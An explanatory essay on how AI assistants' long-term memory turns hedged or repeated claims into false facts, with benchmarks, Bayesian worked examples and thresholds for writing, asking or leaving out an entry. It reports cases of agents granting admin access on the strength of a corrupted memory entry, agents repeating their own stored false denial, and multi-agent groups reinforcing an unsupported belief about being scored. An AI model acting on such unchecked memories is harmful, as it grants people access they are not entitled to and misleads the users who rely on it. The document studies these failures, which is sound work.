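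Reading a draft can change what even a conscientious reviewer remembers. In a 1970s experiment, the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus and her colleagues showed people slides of a car accident, then asked some of them a question that mentioned the wrong road sign. Those people were later much less likely to pick out the sign they had seen than people whose question had mentioned the right one. A mistake in a draft could mislead its reader in the same way. When someone signs a note or report, their memory is supposed to serve as a second source of evidence, but if the draft has altered that memory, they may be confirming the draft with something they learned from it.

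Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, gave 432 people an accurate account of a domestic-violence incident and tested how an AI-generated report affected their memory of it. The team's conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), states that errors in the report could distort both memory and perceptions of the incident, and that actively reviewing the report gave only partial protection. Officers may do better than people in experiments because they took part in the events and have more reason to be careful, or worse because they handle many similar incidents and could confuse one with another.

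Giving reviewers the recording helps only if they watch it. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller and Pierri (2026) had about 900 people answer questions about videos they could play themselves. An ordinary AI assistant improved their accuracy, especially when they hadn't watched the relevant part. Accuracy fell by up to 32% when the assistant was designed to give false answers. Checking less is sensible on average for people who have learned that an assistant is usually right, but it makes them more likely to accept its errors.

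Draft One is designed to make officers read its drafts. It inserts prompts, such as a request to describe a suspect, and the officer has to answer or delete each one before continuing. Departments can also switch on a setting that inserts obvious errors for the officer to find. The sheriff's office in Summit County, Utah, considered this setting essential and used it during a trial. It then decided against buying the product, partly because checking the drafts used up much of the time the software had saved. Sever told the Park Record that he hadn't known the setting existed. He also quoted a sergeant who had taken eight minutes to finish a report that would normally take an hour.

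An officer who spots a planted, absurd sentence is reading the draft but may still miss a plausible error. Having officers write a few lines about what they remember before they open the draft would protect better against altered memories. This would take time, but much less than writing the whole report, and a supervisor could compare the two accounts.

### Laws on disclosure and first drafts

By default, a Draft One report ends with a statement in which the officer acknowledges using the software and vouches for the report as "an accurate representation of my recollection of the reported events". Departments can reword the statement or turn it off. David Ferguson, who heads an association of defence lawyers in Utah, told the Park Record that an officer who relied on such a report could end up testifying to the software's observations instead of their own, and the officer and the court might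 not be able to tell.

Some American states now regulate police reports written with AI. Utah's Senate Bill 180, passed in 2025, requires a report written wholly or partly with generative AI to include a disclaimer, and requires its author to certify that they have checked it for accuracy. California's Senate Bill 524, in force since January 2026, requires the report to disclose the use of AI and name the program, and requires the officer to sign the report. Departments must also keep the first draft for as long as they keep the final report, along with a log of who used the software and which recordings it drew on.

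The rule about first drafts is more useful for finding errors than the rule about disclosure. A disclosure shows a defence lawyer that software wrote some of the report, but not which parts, or whether the officer changed anything. A lawyer who has the first draft can compare it with the final report and see, for example, that a threat attributed to the suspect was in the software's text from the start and that the officer left it alone. Draft One did not keep its original drafts when the Park Record described it in late 2025, although it logged who had used it, when, and with what evidence. Even a saved draft cannot show whether the suspect made the threat. To check that, the lawyer needs the part of the recording that the software took the sentence from, which *From Weapons to Events* lists among the things that anyone contesting an AI-generated claim must have.

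## How wrong entries spread, and when repetition counts as support

In a store that an assistant both reads and writes, a mistake can multiply, because the assistant may retrieve the wrong entry, repeat it in an answer or a summary, and save the repetition as a new entry. If Priya's move to Leeds appears in the staff directory, the minutes and the assistant's memory, but all three entries come from Sam's remark, they count as one piece of evidence, even though they look like three.

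### A false denial, read back four days later

In *Agent memory v2*, the developer ישראל חן describes an agent that stored its own mistake as a fact. On 17 April 2026, someone asked it about Claude Mythos, a real AI model. The agent was running on another model, Sonnet 4.6, which had no access to Mythos, and it confidently replied that Mythos did not exist. Software that summarised conversations then saved the denial under the category "fact", with "summary" as its source. Four days later, someone asked the same question in a new session. The system retrieved the line "Claude Mythos is not a real AI model or cybersecurity system", and the agent repeated it.

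The developer had planned to check new entries, but the program that ran the check had stalled, so the denial entered the database unchecked. Nobody had attacked the system or told it anything false. By the second session, the agent's own earlier sentence looked the same as something a user had confirmed. Ranjan and colleagues found the same confusion in their word-pair test, though without a database in between.

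A doubtful user could not have exposed the error by asking the agent to check its memory, because the memory contained the same error. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), which tests how readily agents defer to what they have stored, found that asking "Are you sure?" generally made results worse, with average drops of about 10% to 28% depending on how the agent kept its history.

### How a guess becomes a fact

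A claim usually first changes when the system extracts it from a conversation. Memory systems save space by keeping the words that answer questions, so they tend to drop hedges and speakers' names. *FACTWASH* (2026) lists what to check for when comparing an entry with its source: a denial that has become an assertion, or a missing "if", hedge, speaker or date. These losses are most common in entries from casual talk. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, cites a count in which 55% of entries drawn from conversational hearsay had lost the signs of how firm the claim was, compared with 7% of those drawn from business email.

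In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) followed a claim from a conversation to an access decision. A user mentioned in passing that Alice had been promoted, and the memory product mem0 recorded this as "Alice's clearance is admin". Both mem0 and a rival, LangMem, rewrote the hedged remark as fact every time, while a store that kept the original words never did. An agent controlling access to a system then granted Alice every administrator-level request, though she was only entitled to view things.

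Kwon also varied the wording of the stored line. When it stated flatly that Alice was an administrator, all five models granted 81% of her requests. When Kwon added "probably", two models granted none and the other three granted between 24% and 40%. Adding "a user states" to the flat version made almost no difference for four of the five models. Losing the hedge therefore harmed decisions more than losing the source. The source is still worth keeping, because without it nobody knows whom to ask.

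A claim that was true at first can cause the same trouble. In another of Kwon's tests, Alice had been an administrator but had lost the role. When the conversation mentioned the change, both products updated their entry and the agent granted no improper requests. When the change happened where the agent could not see it, the old entry stayed, and the agent improperly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. Sam's remark carries the same risk if he learns that evening that Priya's move is off and tells only Lee.

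Many systems periodically rewrite and merge their entries, so a hedge kept in the first version may be lost later. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, followed entries through repeated rewriting and counted those that had changed whether something was planned, uncertain or done. For the model Gemma, the share rose from 16% at extraction to 78% by the fourth round, and for Qwen from 12% to 93%. The records and settings also differed between rounds, so rewriting may not explain the whole rise. Each change can be small. In one conversation, a woman hoped to set up a sports academy and, separately, her friends were described as supportive. The unedited entry said that she was actively building the academy and that they supported her in it.

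### How one claim comes to look like several

Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*, tested what happens when an agent saves what it has just retrieved. They planted a wrong answer to each of 190 questions in four memory systems. In one condition, the system stored the answer once. In another, it also retrieved the answer six times without saving anything. In the third, it saved a new version after each retrieval. They then added the same verified correction to every store and asked the question again.

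When the agent had stored the old answer only once, it never gave that answer and was right 98% of the time, even after reading it six times. When it had saved six further versions, it gave the old answer 20% to 23% of the time, and its accuracy fell to between 64% and 68%. The copies took up most of the places in the search results, which left less room for the correction. They still did after 30 more questions, although the agent had stopped saving new versions.

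The researchers then let only one entry from each family of copies into the context window and barred the whole family once a verified correction contradicted it. Together with a final check against the verified evidence, this raised accuracy from 82.5% to 92.0% with one model and from 78.2% to 91.6% with another. But the method relied on labels, supplied by the test, that showed which entries came from which. When the correction was missing or unreliable, accuracy fell from 38% to 21%, because the system discarded old entries without a sound one to replace them.

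A correction also has to reach the conclusions the assistant drew from the wrong entry. If the assistant has noted that the Hartley account will need a new lead and that Priya's desk will be free, restoring the original record of her office leaves both notes in place. *PACMI* (2026) describes a system that traces which entries depend on a wrong one and marks them as doubtful. In a test with 300 questions, this made the stored entries more accurate but did not significantly improve the final answers. The system also starts from a complete map of these dependencies, which an ordinary memory system does not have.

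When several agents share a store or a message board, they can mistake one another's repetition of a claim for independent support. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026), an analysis of that year's incidents involving large groups of autonomous agents, describes agents that were sure a scorer would read the record of their work. No scorer was reading it, but each agent that repeated the belief made it look better supported to the rest. The agents later began to sign their messages, which let them check who had said something but not whether that agent had its own evidence.

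### NELL and the Brazilian aardvark

Both loops are older than language models. In 2010, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University started NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, a program that collected facts from web pages and used them to learn how to find more. It once classified internet cookies as baked goods. People write about deleting cookies the same way they write about deleting files, so NELL classified computer files as baked goods too. Researchers call this semantic drift. Andrew Carlson, Tom Mitchell and colleagues estimated that 90% of the beliefs NELL added in the first third of a 67-day run were correct, but only 57% of those it added in the last third. NELL would accept a weak candidate if several of its components proposed it, which is sensible when the components are independent, but these had all learned from the same growing store.

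People have created a similar loop between newspapers and Wikipedia. In 2008, an American student jokingly added the nickname "Brazilian aardvark" to the Wikipedia article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon. Newspapers repeated the name, and the Wikipedia article later cited one of them as its source. A reader who followed the footnote would have found a real newspaper article that appeared to confirm the claim. The cartoonist Randall Munroe named this process "citogenesis" in 2011.

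Wikipedia keeps every past version of an article, so anyone can see that the nickname appeared there before it appeared in the papers. Many assistants overwrite old memory entries when they update them, so the record of what came first is lost.

### Testing memory one stage at a time

Most tests of memory systems score answers to questions asked after a long series of conversations. A wrong answer could mean that the system stored something false, failed to update an entry, or ignored a correct one. In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) test these stages separately. They generated 30,073 rounds of conversation between an assistant and 20 invented users, and listed almost 15,000 facts that a system should store. After each session, a language model compares what the system stored with the list.

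In part of the test, the researchers had the assistant mention false details that resembled true ones and that the user did not confirm. In one example, the assistant recalls that a user's friends Linda and Mark had been supportive, the user replies by thanking "Linda and Joseph", and the memory records Mark. "False-memory resistance" is the share of these planted details that a system keeps out of memory. It measures whether a system stores the assistant's own unsupported statements, as happened with the denial about Claude Mythos, but not how the system treats a remark by a third person such as Sam.

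The table gives the results for the shorter of the test's two sets of conversations. The third column is 100% minus the resistance score.

| System | Wanted facts stored | Planted false details stored | Accuracy of all entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 43.2% | 60.9% |
| Mem0-Graph | 43.3% | 44.3% | 61.9% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 19.2% | 32.3% |
| MemOS | 74.1% | 55.1% | 59.6% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 48.2% | 60.8% |

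No system reached 62% accuracy. Most errors were extra entries that matched nothing on the researchers' list. For entries that matched, accuracy was between 86% and 92%.

Chen and colleagues describe a trade-off. MemOS stored the most wanted facts but resisted only 45% of the planted details, while Memobase resisted 81% but failed to store 85% of the facts it should have kept. Memobase seems to have missed true and false details alike, and only MemOS stored wanted facts much more often than planted ones. The comparison is rough because the two measures may use different standards for a match. Some of the researchers work for MemTensor, which develops MemOS.

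Newer systems have passed 62%. *MemReader* (2026) reports that one version of its model found 96.6% of the wanted facts and a smaller version reached 95.7% accuracy. Other high figures are not comparable. *Beyond Static Summarization* (2026) reports 94.7% accuracy for its own system but also calls Memobase's accuracy good, which makes sense only if the paper counts only matching entries. *NLPG* (2026) likewise lists Memobase's "memory accuracy" as 92.24%, which is Chen and colleagues' figure for matching entries.

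A system can also achieve good accuracy by storing very little. In the comparison in *TRUSTMEM* (2026), the most accurate system missed most of the useful memories. The trade-off persists in longer conversations, where the system presented in *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) found more of the wanted facts than its rivals but trailed the best of them on both accuracy and resistance to false details.

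Even a low error rate adds up over many entries, as it does over the sentences of a patient note. In *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (Shutova, Olenina and colleagues, 2026), agents kept a record of who owed money to whom over hundreds of messages. They handled the vast majority of messages correctly, but occasionally skipped a payment, invented one or recorded one twice.

### What a second report is worth

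Suppose a colleague, Jo, also says that Priya is moving to Leeds. How much more confident this should make the assistant depends on how Jo came to say it.

Say the assistant begins by giving the move a 5% chance. If Priya is moving, there is an 80% chance that Sam will mention it. If she isn't, there is still a 4% chance that he will, because he has misheard something or guessed wrong. His remark is therefore 20 times likelier if the claim is true. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds before the remark by this ratio:

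odds after = odds before × P(remark | true) / P(remark | false)

A claim with a 5% chance of being true has odds of 1 to 19. One remark from a fairly reliable colleague multiplies those odds by 20, which makes them 20 to 19, or about 51%.

If Jo's report is independent and equally reliable, the assistant can multiply the odds by 20 again, which gives 400 to 19, or 95%. "Independent" here means that, whether the claim is true or false, Sam's remark makes Jo no more or less likely to say the same. Independent reports can still agree, and usually will if the claim is true.

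If Jo is only repeating Sam, she would have said it whether or not Priya was moving, so the ratio for her report is 1 and the probability stays at 51%. An assistant that counted Sam's remark and two copies of it as three independent reports would reach 99.8%.

Usually the assistant doesn't know which case it is in. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Jo is repeating Sam, and that if so she was certain to speak. The probability of hearing from her is then:

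if Priya is moving: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.90

if she isn't: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.52

The ratio is about 1.73, which raises the probability from 51% to 65%. This is well below 73%, the midpoint between 51% and 95%, because Jo's speaking up is itself a sign that she is repeating Sam. Someone with separate information might have said nothing, so once Jo has spoken, the chance that she is repeating him rises from 50% to 70%.

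| Chance beforehand that Jo is repeating Sam | Chance that Priya is moving, after both reports |
|---|---|
| 0% | 95% |
| 10% | 86% |
| 25% | 76% |
| 50% | 65% |
| 75% | 57% |
| 100% | 51% |

Even a 10% chance that Jo is repeating Sam raises the assistant's chance of being wrong about Priya from 5% to 14%.

The table assumes that repeating a claim adds no evidence for it, which is often too strict. If Jo sits next to Priya and would have noticed that the story was wrong, her repeating it is some evidence. A second report can also add evidence when two people heard the same source separately. Suppose Sam and Jo both heard Priya's manager speak, and that each passes on a real announcement 90% of the time and wrongly reports one 1% of the time. If one such report still makes the claim only 51% likely, the second raises that to about 58%. The second report makes it less likely that Sam misheard,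 but it cannot show whether the manager was right. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) makes the general point that counting reports from a shared source only once discards some evidence when each report is noisy. An instruction to discount repeated reports can therefore discount them too much as well as too little.

### Why copies are hard to recognise

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most language models gave an exact repeat much less weight than a new message. But colleagues and summarising software rarely repeat a claim in exactly the same words.

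*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested ways of spotting duplicated news reports. A detector based on text similarity never recognised an article that a language model had rewritten. Checking whether a report added new names or quotations worked better. This caught most of the rewrites by one model, but only 17% of real articles derived from the same source, and someone could defeat it by inventing a few details. Even if a detector misses only one copy in ten, the model judging the claim may still count one source as two.

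An agent can record one payment twice, but merging entries that look alike can cause the opposite error. In the accounts that Shutova and colleagues examined, an agent recorded one €18 round of drinks twice, as "drinks" and as "beers at the pub". It also merged two museum payments, €45 by Alice and €48 by Bob, into one payment by Alice. Wording was a poor guide in both cases. Noting which message each payment came from would have shown which entries were duplicates.

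Two reports can rest on the same evidence even if neither copies the other. If Sam and Jo both saw Priya looking at flats in Leeds, they could each conclude that she was moving without speaking to each other, and both would be wrong if she was helping her brother. In an experiment in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), several agents read the same feed and drew conclusions from it. They accepted a rumour more than half the time, whether they decided by majority vote or had a judge review it, even though the judge could read the original material.

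Asking several models to check a claim has the same weakness. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) cites a test by Kohli in which nine leading models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. The models tended to make the same mistakes, so their nine verdicts carried about as much information as two independent votes. If the assistant has misread Sam's "moving", a second model that reads the same transcript may well misread it too. A message from the personnel department would be better support, as long as nobody there relied on the assistant's entry.

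### GovMem: when not to write

*When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026) turns this reasoning into GovMem, a procedure for deciding which lessons from AI agents' work logs should go into long-term memory. GovMem first groups similar observations into a candidate entry. It then estimates how much independent support the candidate has, treating observations that share a prompt, a tool or an earlier event as connected. Next, it looks for evidence against the candidate and checks where the claim applies. Finally, it writes the entry, rejects it or sends it to a person for review.

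Their main measure is "false promotion", the share of written entries that should not have been written. In synthetic tests, writing whatever appeared often enough captured every valid entry, but 59.7% of what it wrote was false. Counting distinct sources instead gave 62.5% false entries and captured only half the valid ones. With the full version of GovMem, 4.0% of written entries were false and 96.0% of valid entries were written, with 15.1% of candidates sent to review. The synthetic data favoured GovMem because the researchers had filled the data with the kinds of trap GovMem is designed to catch.

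They next tried 120 real candidates from their own projects, which people had labelled by hand.

| Rule for writing | Written entries that were false | Valid entries written automatically | Candidates sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition alone | 44.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Source and scope checks | 37.1% | 98.5% | 4.2% |
| Dependency checks (GovMem) | 3.2% | 44.8% | 69.2% |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 9.7% | 97.0% | 37.5% |
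| Review everything not independent | 3.3% | 88.1% | 49.2% |

GovMem kept its error rate low mostly by leaving candidate entries undecided. It wrote only 31 of the 120, and one of those 31 was false. On the 35 candidates that the researchers held back for a final test, 11.1% of the entries it wrote were false, with an uncertainty range of 0% to 37.5%.

A much simpler rule did as well as GovMem on false entries. It sent every candidate without independent support to review and applied the ordinary source and scope checks to the rest. It also wrote almost twice as many of the valid entries and sent fewer candidates to people. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that GovMem does not beat this rule, but suggest that GovMem may still suit organisations that want a detailed record of each decision. For most purposes, checking whether support is independent seems to provide most of the benefit. In a subset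 of 83 candidates, relying on repetition alone produced false entries in 15% of the cases with independent support and in all seven where nobody knew how the reports were connected. This small sample suggests that an assistant should not assume reports are independent when it doesn't know.

The last test used logs from two outside systems that write code. The researchers picked the 133 candidates that mattered most for judging the method: 11 that had passed an automatic verification check, 72 that GovMem would have written although an earlier analysis had found them suspicious, and 50 borderline cases. Human reviewers judged none safe to write automatically, rejecting 114 and leaving 19 for further review. All 11 "verified" candidates failed, often because the apparent proof was a standard message from testing software or the agent's own account of what it was trying to do.

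Because of this selection, the result does not give the error rate for ordinary candidates. The two reviewers also often disagreed. They gave the same label to 78 of the 133, and their kappa was only 0.208 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Most disagreements were about whether to reject a candidate or leave it for review, and the two never initially considered the same candidate safe, so the finding that nothing was safe is better supported than the split between 114 and 19. Low agreement is a bigger problem for any system that relies on review, because two careful people may decide differently about the same claim.

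### What a false entry does to the next reader

Qi and colleagues designed an experiment on the harm that false entries cause, but did not run it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar one in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*. Six agents worked for six rounds with a shared memory, using invented facts whose true sources the researchers had fixed in advance. Another agent then answered questions from the memory alone. When the memory held a false claim and nothing to contradict it, that agent repeated the claim 97% to 99% of the time. This is unsurprising, since the agent had no other information, but a colleague who looks up Priya's office in the directory usually has none either.

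The experiment also shows a limit of requiring independent support. The team tested three rules that discount copies, including the review rule that had worked so well for Qi and colleagues. Together, the rules let in 12% to 31% of the false claims, depending on the model, but only 5% to 13% of the true ones. Rewording probably explains part of this, since a false claim in new words can pass for a second source, while a true claim that only one agent knows has no second source. Such claims are common in offices, where Priya might tell one person that she has moved desks and nobody mentions it again.

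A rule that accepted claims only from types of source marked as authoritative did better. It let in 12% to 16% of the false claims, and the reader then gave false answers 6% to 9% of the time. For the directory, such a rule would accept changes of office only from the personnel department. The rule failed completely in scenarios that depended on facts without an authoritative source. It also relied on correct labels, so it let false claims through when a reworded copy carried the label of an authoritative source.

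Kwon found that a second source can correct decisions as well as entries. When the access agent could check its memory against a separate and accurate directory, the three models tested granted no access wrongly and still approved the legitimate requests. This is a further reason not to update the staff directory from Sam's remark. The assistant can use the directory to check what it overhears as long as the directory's information comes from elsewhere. If the assistant copies the remark into the directory, the entry will match what Sam said whether he is right or wrong.

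The assistant can also ask Jo how she knows. If she says Sam told her, the probability falls back from 65% to 51%. If she says she has seen the transfer letter, her report is independent of his, and the probability rises to at least 95%. Whether that is high enough to change the directory depends on how harmful a false entry would be compared with a missed one.

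## How sure an assistant should be before it writes

Sam's remark made it 51% likely that Priya is moving, and an independent report from Jo would raise that to 95%. Whether either figure justifies changing the directory depends on how much harm would come from recording a false move or missing a real one. Many memory systems use a rule that ignores those harms. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives a rule for storing an event when its importance exceeds a threshold. Importance can mean how surprising the event is, how large a reward came with it, or a score from 1 to 10 that a language model assigns. A claim can score highly on all three and still be false. Scoring by surprise even favours doubtful claims, since news that Priya is moving is more surprising than news that she is staying because it was less likely to begin with. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey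 of agents with lasting memory, found no widely used criterion for what to keep that also considers authority and provenance.

### Weighing a false entry against a missed one

Let p be the probability that the claim is true, L the cost of a false entry and M the cost of a missed one. If the assistant writes the claim, it makes a mistake only when the claim is false, so the expected cost is (1 − p)L. If it leaves the claim out, it makes a mistake only when the claim is true, and the expected cost is pM. Writing is better when

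(1 − p)L < pM, or equivalently p > L / (L + M)

The right-hand side is the writing threshold, and it depends only on the ratio of the two losses. Suppose a missed entry wastes ten minutes, because a colleague finds Priya's old office in the directory and has to write and ask her. That loss is small because the personnel department will soon update the directory itself. Suppose a false entry wastes ninety minutes, because her laptop goes to Leeds and somebody has to trace it. With ten minutes as the unit, L = 9 and M = 1, so the threshold is 0.9.

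The claim must be at least nine times as likely to be true as false. Sam's remark alone falls far short of that, but an independent report from Jo would be enough.

The formula needs a value for p, but a model's own confidence may be a poor guide to it. The formula also assumes that a true entry does no harm. If Priya has not announced her move, even an accurate entry does some harm, which must be subtracted from M. Where the harm outweighs the benefit, as with her hospital treatment, M is negative and no probability is high enough to justify writing the entry. In *Proactive Service Agents*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) model agents that act unprompted. They keep permission separate from the probabilities, in a ledger that changes only when someone verifiably grants, alters or withdraws it.

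### When a question is worth its cost

The assistant can also ask. Suppose a question takes three minutes, or 0.3 units, and the answer is always right. Asking then loses 0.3 units however likely the claim is. Leaving the claim out loses p units on average, which is less than 0.3 when p is below 0.30. Writing it loses 9(1 − p) on average, which is less than 0.3 when p is above about 0.97. The assistant should therefore leave the claim out when p is below 0.30, ask when p is between 0.30 and 0.97, and write without asking when p is above 0.97. For a question that takes c units, the two boundaries are c/M and 1 − c/L.

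| Evidence that Priya is moving | Probability | Cost of leaving it out | Cost of writing | Cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 5% | 0.5 min | 86 min | 3 min |
| Sam's remark | 51% | 5 min | 44 min | 3 min |
| Sam, and Jo, who may be repeating him | 65% | 6 min | 32 min | 3 min |
| Sam, and Jo independently | 95% | 10 min | 4 min | 3 min |
| A notice from personnel (assumed reliability) | 99% | 10 min | 1 min | 3 min |

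Two independent reports would justify an entry if the assistant had nobody to ask. When it can ask, spending three minutes on a question is still slightly better than taking a 5% risk of losing an hour and a half.

Doctors face the same choice when they can treat a patient, withhold treatment or order a test. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two thresholds. Below the "testing" threshold the doctor withholds treatment, above the "test-treatment" threshold the doctor treats without further tests, and between them the doctor tests. Both thresholds depend on how reliable and risky the test is as well as on the treatment. *Value of Information* (2026) applies similar reasoning to conversations. Its agent estimates how much better it could act after hearing the answer to each possible question, subtracts a penalty for asking, and stops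 asking once no question has a positive net value. In the directory example, a perfect answer is worth at most 0.9 units (when p = 0.9), so a question that took longer than nine minutes would never be worth asking.

People sometimes give wrong answers, and *CAPTURE* (2026), a study of how agents should respond to apparent changes in a user's preferences, models this as a fixed probability of error. If 5% of answers about Priya are wrong, whether the true answer is yes or no, and the assistant always acts on the answer, the range of confidence in which it should ask shrinks to about 54% to 96%. Sam's remark, at 51%, then falls just below that range. Whom the assistant asks matters, because Sam may only be repeating a rumour, while Priya is hardly ever wrong about where she works. *CAPTURE* presents its result as showing what asking makes possible, and does not measure how accurate people's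 answers are.

People follow a rougher version of this rule. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) gave 125 people scenes such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks there are. When the list of drinks was long, participants chose to ask what the customer wanted more often if they had no clue about the customer's preference. Uncertainty made no clear difference to how often they asked when the list was short enough to name every drink.

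A second experiment, with 118 people, varied the seriousness of a mistake, from opening the wrong kitchen cabinet to breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Any uncertainty raised the rated likelihood of asking by about 20 points out of 100, but more uncertainty did not raise it further. This fits the idea that an assistant should ask when its uncertainty falls within a certain range, and that extra doubt within that range does not call for a second question. A more serious mistake added only about 4 points, a small effect given the difference in damage, though participants were only imagining that damage.

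### When the missing entry is the dangerous one

An assistant in a clinic may overhear a patient's daughter tell her brother, "I think Mum came out in a rash on penicillin." If that is true and the chart omits it, a doctor may prescribe a drug that causes a serious reaction, whereas recording it when it is false means the patient gets a second-choice antibiotic. With the earlier values swapped, so that L = 1 and M = 9, the threshold drops from 0.9 to 0.1. A claim that is 51% likely to be true is then well above the threshold, though it was far below the one for an office directory.

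The clinic can usually ask the patient. If the penalty for asking is again 0.3, the assistant should leave the allergy out when its confidence is below about 0.03, ask when it is between that and 0.70, and record the allergy without asking when it is higher. A doctor already talking to the patient can ask in a few seconds, which lowers the penalty and widens the range in which asking makes sense.

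However, the allergy field shouldn't have a single threshold, because the harm from a false or missing entry depends on the drug and on what the patient is likely to need. For a patient with chest pain, a false entry like the aspirin allergy in Fox and colleagues' test of medical scribes might be as dangerous as a missed allergy.

A low threshold also lets in many false entries. A claim that barely passes a threshold of 0.1 is false nine times out of ten. For example, many people carry a penicillin allergy label from childhood, and most of them tolerate the drug when tested. Doctors who know this may ignore the true labels as well, a harm that L leaves out if it covers only one patient. Wording such as "possible reaction, reported by daughter, unconfirmed" avoids some of that harm while still warning the doctor.

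### Whether reuse calls for a higher bar

Many people and programs may use the same record, which can multiply the harm from a missing entry as well as from a false one. Repeated use therefore doesn't by itself justify the common view that an assistant needs more certainty to write a claim down than to mention it. Du rightly warns that one bad write can pollute an agent's memory for many later steps, but that warning covers only false entries. If ten people look up Priya's office, a false entry can mislead all ten, and a missing one can inconvenience all ten. The threshold becomes 10L / (10L + 10M), which simplifies to the original L / (L + M).

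Reuse makes asking more worthwhile because the assistant asks once and all ten readers benefit. With ten uses, L = 90 and M = 10, so if asking counts as a loss of 0.3, it is worth doing whenever p lies between 0.03 and 0.997. The assistant should then write without asking only when it is almost certain. It should also be less willing to drop an unlikely claim without asking, so it would be a mistake to respond to reuse by leaving more out.

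Reuse raises the threshold only if it multiplies the harm from false entries by more than the harm from missed ones. This can happen when people notice and fill gaps but don't notice falsehoods. Suppose half the readers who find a blank look up the answer and enter it, while only one reader in ten spots and corrects a false entry. In a record that stays in use, a blank then affects two readers on average and a false entry affects ten. The harm becomes 2 for a missed entry and 90 for a false one, which raises the threshold from 0.9 to about 0.98.

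Agents seem to miss false entries in memory. In the shared-memory experiment by Li, Wang and colleagues, an agent with nothing to contradict a false claim nearly always repeated it. Memory can even make an agent fail at a task it could otherwise do. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examines cases in which an agent completed a task three times out of three without memory and then failed with it. In one, the agent's memory contained advice to wait for the reading to level off when measuring a melting point. The agent applied this to a task that only required the reading to pass a certain value, and kept waiting after it had the answer. The advice may have been sound for the task it came from, but the agent would have done no worse here without it.

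The other half of the premise, that readers notice blanks, holds only some of the time. In *DyadMem*, Tao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 20 models build memories from long series of generated conversations and then use those memories to answer questions. On average, the 16 open models answered 47.7% correctly, declined to answer 30.6%, and got about 22% wrong. The four closed models answered 57.4% correctly and declined 24.6%. So when the models failed to give a correct answer, they declined somewhat more than half the time. Both groups scored above 90% when given the right memories directly, so most of the loss came from building and searching the memory.

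Priya's directory entry already names an office, so if she moves and nobody updates it, the entry will be wrong with no sign that it is. In *BlindToChange*, Pruthi (2026) tested whether agents notice this kind of change by asking them for recommendations when a recent event had ruled out the obvious choice, such as a museum that had temporarily closed. Agents scored up to 27.5 points lower when they had to discover the event themselves than when they were asked about it directly. In more than half the failures, the agent had not searched to see whether the relevant fact had changed.

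The usual reason for a higher threshold is therefore weak for updates. If nobody maintained the directory, missing a real move could mislead as many people as recording a false one, and for as long. The two errors would do about equal harm, and the threshold would be close to 0.5. The argument for 0.9 depends on the personnel department catching real moves soon and having no reason to look for moves that never happened.

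### Courses between ignoring and writing

Using a fact once, as when the assistant suggests trains to Leeds for Lee's visit to Priya, does little harm if the fact is false. If a wrong suggestion wastes ten seconds and a right one saves a minute, the assistant should make the suggestion when the probability that the fact is true is above 10/70, or about 0.14. Sam's remark is easily reliable enough for that. But the assistant keeps no record of the fact, so it cannot help the next person who needs Priya's address.

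A provisional note records the claim without presenting it as settled. The table compares it with the other options, using invented but plausible figures. Readers still spend four minutes checking a note that is true, and a false one wastes two minutes.

| Course | Cost if Priya is moving | Cost if she isn't | Cheapest when p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the claim out | 10 min | 0 min | below 0.25 |
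| Make a provisional note | 4 min | 2 min | 0.25 to 0.50 |
| Ask | 3 min | 3 min | 0.50 to 0.97 |
| Change the entry | 0 min | 90 min | above 0.97 |

The expected loss from each course of action, plotted against p, is a straight line, and the thresholds are the points where a different line becomes the lowest. Tang and colleagues use the same construction for a single choice among several interventions, and add that staying silent has value because the agent may learn more by waiting. At 51%, making a note about Priya and asking a question have almost the same expected loss, so the assistant might reasonably make the note in January and ask only when somebody needs the address.

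The note needs an expiry date, which can be based on how quickly the personnel department records moves. Suppose 95% of real moves in March appear in its records by mid-April, and imaginary ones never do. If nothing has appeared by then, the odds of the move fall from 20:19 to 1:19, which is the original 5% probability, and the assistant can delete the note. An earlier date would discard more true claims, while a later one would give more readers time to mistake the note for a fact.

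A note is also useful only if someone returns to it, and agents are unreliable at this. *OptionWorld* (2026), a test of long-term personal assistants, describes an assistant that had to settle a consultation by day 22. By day 15 the people it needed were available and it was allowed to ask them, but it never returned to the matter. Agents did better when earlier feedback had spelled out how to revise a request. When an assistant writes a provisional note, the software should therefore schedule the follow-up instead of relying on the model to return to it.

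Asking about twenty overheard remarks a day, at three minutes each, would take an hour of somebody's time. An assistant that asks about everything also makes its questions less useful, because people who answer in a hurry make more mistakes. If 10% of answers are wrong, the range of confidence in which asking is worthwhile shrinks to between about 0.67 and 0.95.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person's attention. The model has separate penalties for interrupting the person, for the time they spend answering and for delaying the task. An agent can also search existing records before or after it asks, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. In the model, each failed search makes the next less likely to succeed. If there is a 60% chance that Lee's mail contains an announcement of the move, and each search has a 50%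 chance of finding an announcement that is there, the first search has a 30% chance of success. The second has a 21% chance if the first fails, and the third a 14% chance if both fail.

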